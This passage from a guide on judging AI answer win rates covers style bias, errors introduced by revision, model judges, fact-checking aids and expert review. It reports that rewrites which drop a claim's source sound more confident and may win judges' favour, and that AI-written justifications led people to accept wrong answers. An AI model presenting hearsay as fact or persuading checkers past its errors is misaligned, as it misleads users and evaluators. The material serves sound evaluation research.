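In the 200-pair example, the new answers won 65% of the pairs in which both answers were equally accurate, perhaps because of their wording or because they were more useful. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can rewrite some original answers in the new version's style, have someone confirm that every claim is unchanged, and ask judges to compare the rewrites with the originals. If the rewrites win 60%, wording alone can explain about 10 of the 15 points above an even split. This test resembles the experiments with and without formatting, but adds a fact-check of both versions.

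As with hedging, users can have opposite preferences even when the average win rate is close to 50%. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table wins 54% of comparisons against the same answer without one, although 42% of users prefer the version without.

### Looking for errors that a revision introduces

A revised answer can fix one mistake and add another. *FACTWASH* (2026) concerns rewrites that present hearsay as fact by omitting its source. For example, "The neighbour thinks the shop has closed" might become "The shop has closed". The rewrite is shorter and sounds more confident, so judges may well prefer it.

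To find such errors, a checker can mark every claim that the revision added, removed or changed, then check those claims against sources. The evaluator should report the number of mistakes fixed and the number introduced separately. If the new answers in the 200-pair example were revisions, they would have corrected 20 wrong answers and made 50 correct answers wrong, a net loss of 30 correct answers.

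Software can find some of these changes but may raise many false alarms. In a test on machine-written news summaries, the *FACTWASH* tool blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators had called clean. The test was partly unfair because a news summary can reasonably leave out the name of a news agency.

#### A study of revisions based on user feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied whether user feedback helps a model revise its answers. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to technical questions, then had Gemini 3 Flash revise each answer twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the mistake and once without. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Gemini fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without. For the real complaints, the figures were 89% and 70%.

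A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. It more often preferred the one made without feedback, both for planted errors and for real complaints. The table covers only the pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Problem | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
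| Real complaint | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |

Every comparison between two answers in this study used a model judge, so the reported win rates are not human win rates. The researchers tried the task with people on a small scale and found it very difficult because the answers were long and covered too many subjects.

A model also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with a human check when the errors were planted (kappa 0.81) but poorly when the complaints were real (0.24), so the 34% for real complaints is much less reliable than the 54.6% for planted errors. The model had instructions to look for new errors too, but the human annotators said they couldn't rule these out. The researchers assume that the judge was wrong whenever it rejected the fixed answer, but it may have been right if that answer contained a new and worse mistake.

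The study is good evidence that a model judge can miss a correction when the two answers also differ in other ways. It doesn't show how often revising an answer with feedback makes it more accurate overall. To measure that, people who know the subject would have to check every claim the revisions changed.

### What helps people find errors

Extra time and a search engine help judges less than one might expect. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to spend about 20 minutes researching whether an AI model's answer was right. The 48 questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They got 73 to 74% of the questions right, but would have got 75% by accepting every AI answer. A list of research questions written by the model didn't help.

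After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for one part of an answer and trusted the rest. Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and also scored 73% on average. Two of them beat all 106 of the others, though two did very badly. Fact-checkers may do better if they research the question before reading the answer, but ten people are too few to show this.

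#### Source documents

The form of the evidence people see makes a large difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an explanation from a model told to justify the answer.

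The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. Because 30% of answers were wrong, these two figures also imply how many errors people caught:

share of wrong answers caught = 50% + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3).

| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
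| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, but people with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. They scored well overall because they accepted almost every answer and most were right. Evaluators testing an aid should therefore report separately how it affects people's ability to catch wrong answers.

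People given the three paragraphs took over a quarter less time than those given the full article, but they rejected more of the correct answers (about 16%, compared with 9%). The full article may be worth the extra time for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of the text.

Jain and colleagues found a similar result with crowdworkers who checked sentences from Gemini's answers. On the 280 sentences that their fact-checking model was least sure about, people were right 69.3% of the time on their own and 73.3% when they saw the model's search results and the passages it had quoted. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped people when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. In these experiments, which covered 611 of the sentences the model was less sure about, people checked only about 14 an hour.

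The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the model's verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An evaluator who uses the same checkers for months should test from time to time whether the aids still help them.

#### Written critiques and arguments

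Written arguments for or against an answer are another kind of aid. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading AI arguments. When people read arguments for both statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, and was wrong half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several readers' votes with unequal weights raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

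These gains are large, but initial accuracy was low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, a single reader was only slightly more accurate than chance. Other results are weaker. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with sceptical views about COVID-19 reached 69.0% accuracy after a debate and 64.3% after hearing one adviser, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Jain and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both verdicts and found no benefit.

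Evaluators who give checkers written critiques should cover both answers, because a one-sided critique can persuade people that a correct answer is wrong. Each critique should also quote its source so the checker can check the critique's claims.

#### Experts

Expert review can remove many errors when the expert can recognise them. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a study in which clinicians' corrections reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, editing a note took an average of 4.5 minutes. Clinicians found missing information harder to spot than incorrect information, which is another reason to list what an answer should contain before reading it.

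These aids are meant for the people checking facts, not for judges who stand in for ordinary users.

### When a model can assist

A model can save work by suggesting claims for people to check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a model flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI research papers, and people confirmed 83.2% of them. But when researchers planted 90 mistakes to test the same model, it found only 60% of them. If people check only what a model flags, they won't see the errors it missed. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on model judges' criticisms, uses this approach to reduce the work, despite that limitation.

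People can estimate how many errors a model missed by checking a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 claims and people confirm 80 as errors. They then check a random 100 of the remaining 900 claims and find five errors, which suggests about 45 in all 900. The estimated total is 125 errors, of which the model found 64%.

Some models are much better at catching errors than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57 to 73% of subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while the weakest caught less than 5% even of blatant ones. Combining several models can catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up. The seven errors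 that every system missed were all omissions.

A model can also decide the easy cases. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. When they sent people the 15% of sentences on which the runs agreed least, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, or 91.3% if the people also saw the quoted evidence. This works only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, which an evaluator should test on claims that people have already checked.

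#### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers often justify using a model as a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human votes, but a model that learns to predict those votes will also reproduce the voters' mistakes. In the 200-pair example, a model that matched every vote would choose the wrong answer in 27 of the 70 pairs where only one answer was right. A model that chose the right answer in all 70 of those pairs and matched the votes in the other 130 would agree with people only 86.5% of the time, so ranking by agreement would place it below the model that made more errors.

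Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the answer users preferred in Search Arena as the correct one. Three experts who judged 100 of the same answer pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Jha found that model judges tend to agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so their high agreement with crowdworkers may partly mean that both miss the same errors.

A model may also be worse at judging errors that it can't correct without help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare a smaller model's revisions, one of which had fixed a planted error. Gemini chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. An evaluator should therefore test a model judge on pairs with known errors, including some that the model failed to correct, before relying on it to measure accuracy.

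### Checklist for a published win rate

| Question | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|
| What did the new answers compete against? | The figure may reflect a weak rival and not the effect of the change. |
| How did ties and "both bad" votes count? | Don't compare the figure with 50%. |
| Were the judges people or a model, and could they tell which answer was new? | Don't assume that it is a human win rate or that the test was blind. |
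| How many different prompts and judges were there? | The margin of error may be much wider than the number of votes suggests. |
| How many versions did the developer test? | Part of the lead may be luck and could disappear in a fresh test. |
| Are the new answers longer or more heavily formatted? | Read some pairs to see whether the extra text is useful. |
| Did other people check the facts in the same pairs? | Accuracy may have risen or fallen. |
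| Who won when only one answer was right? | Judges may have preferred many of the wrong answers. |
| Did anyone look for errors that the change introduced? | A list of corrected mistakes may leave out new ones. |
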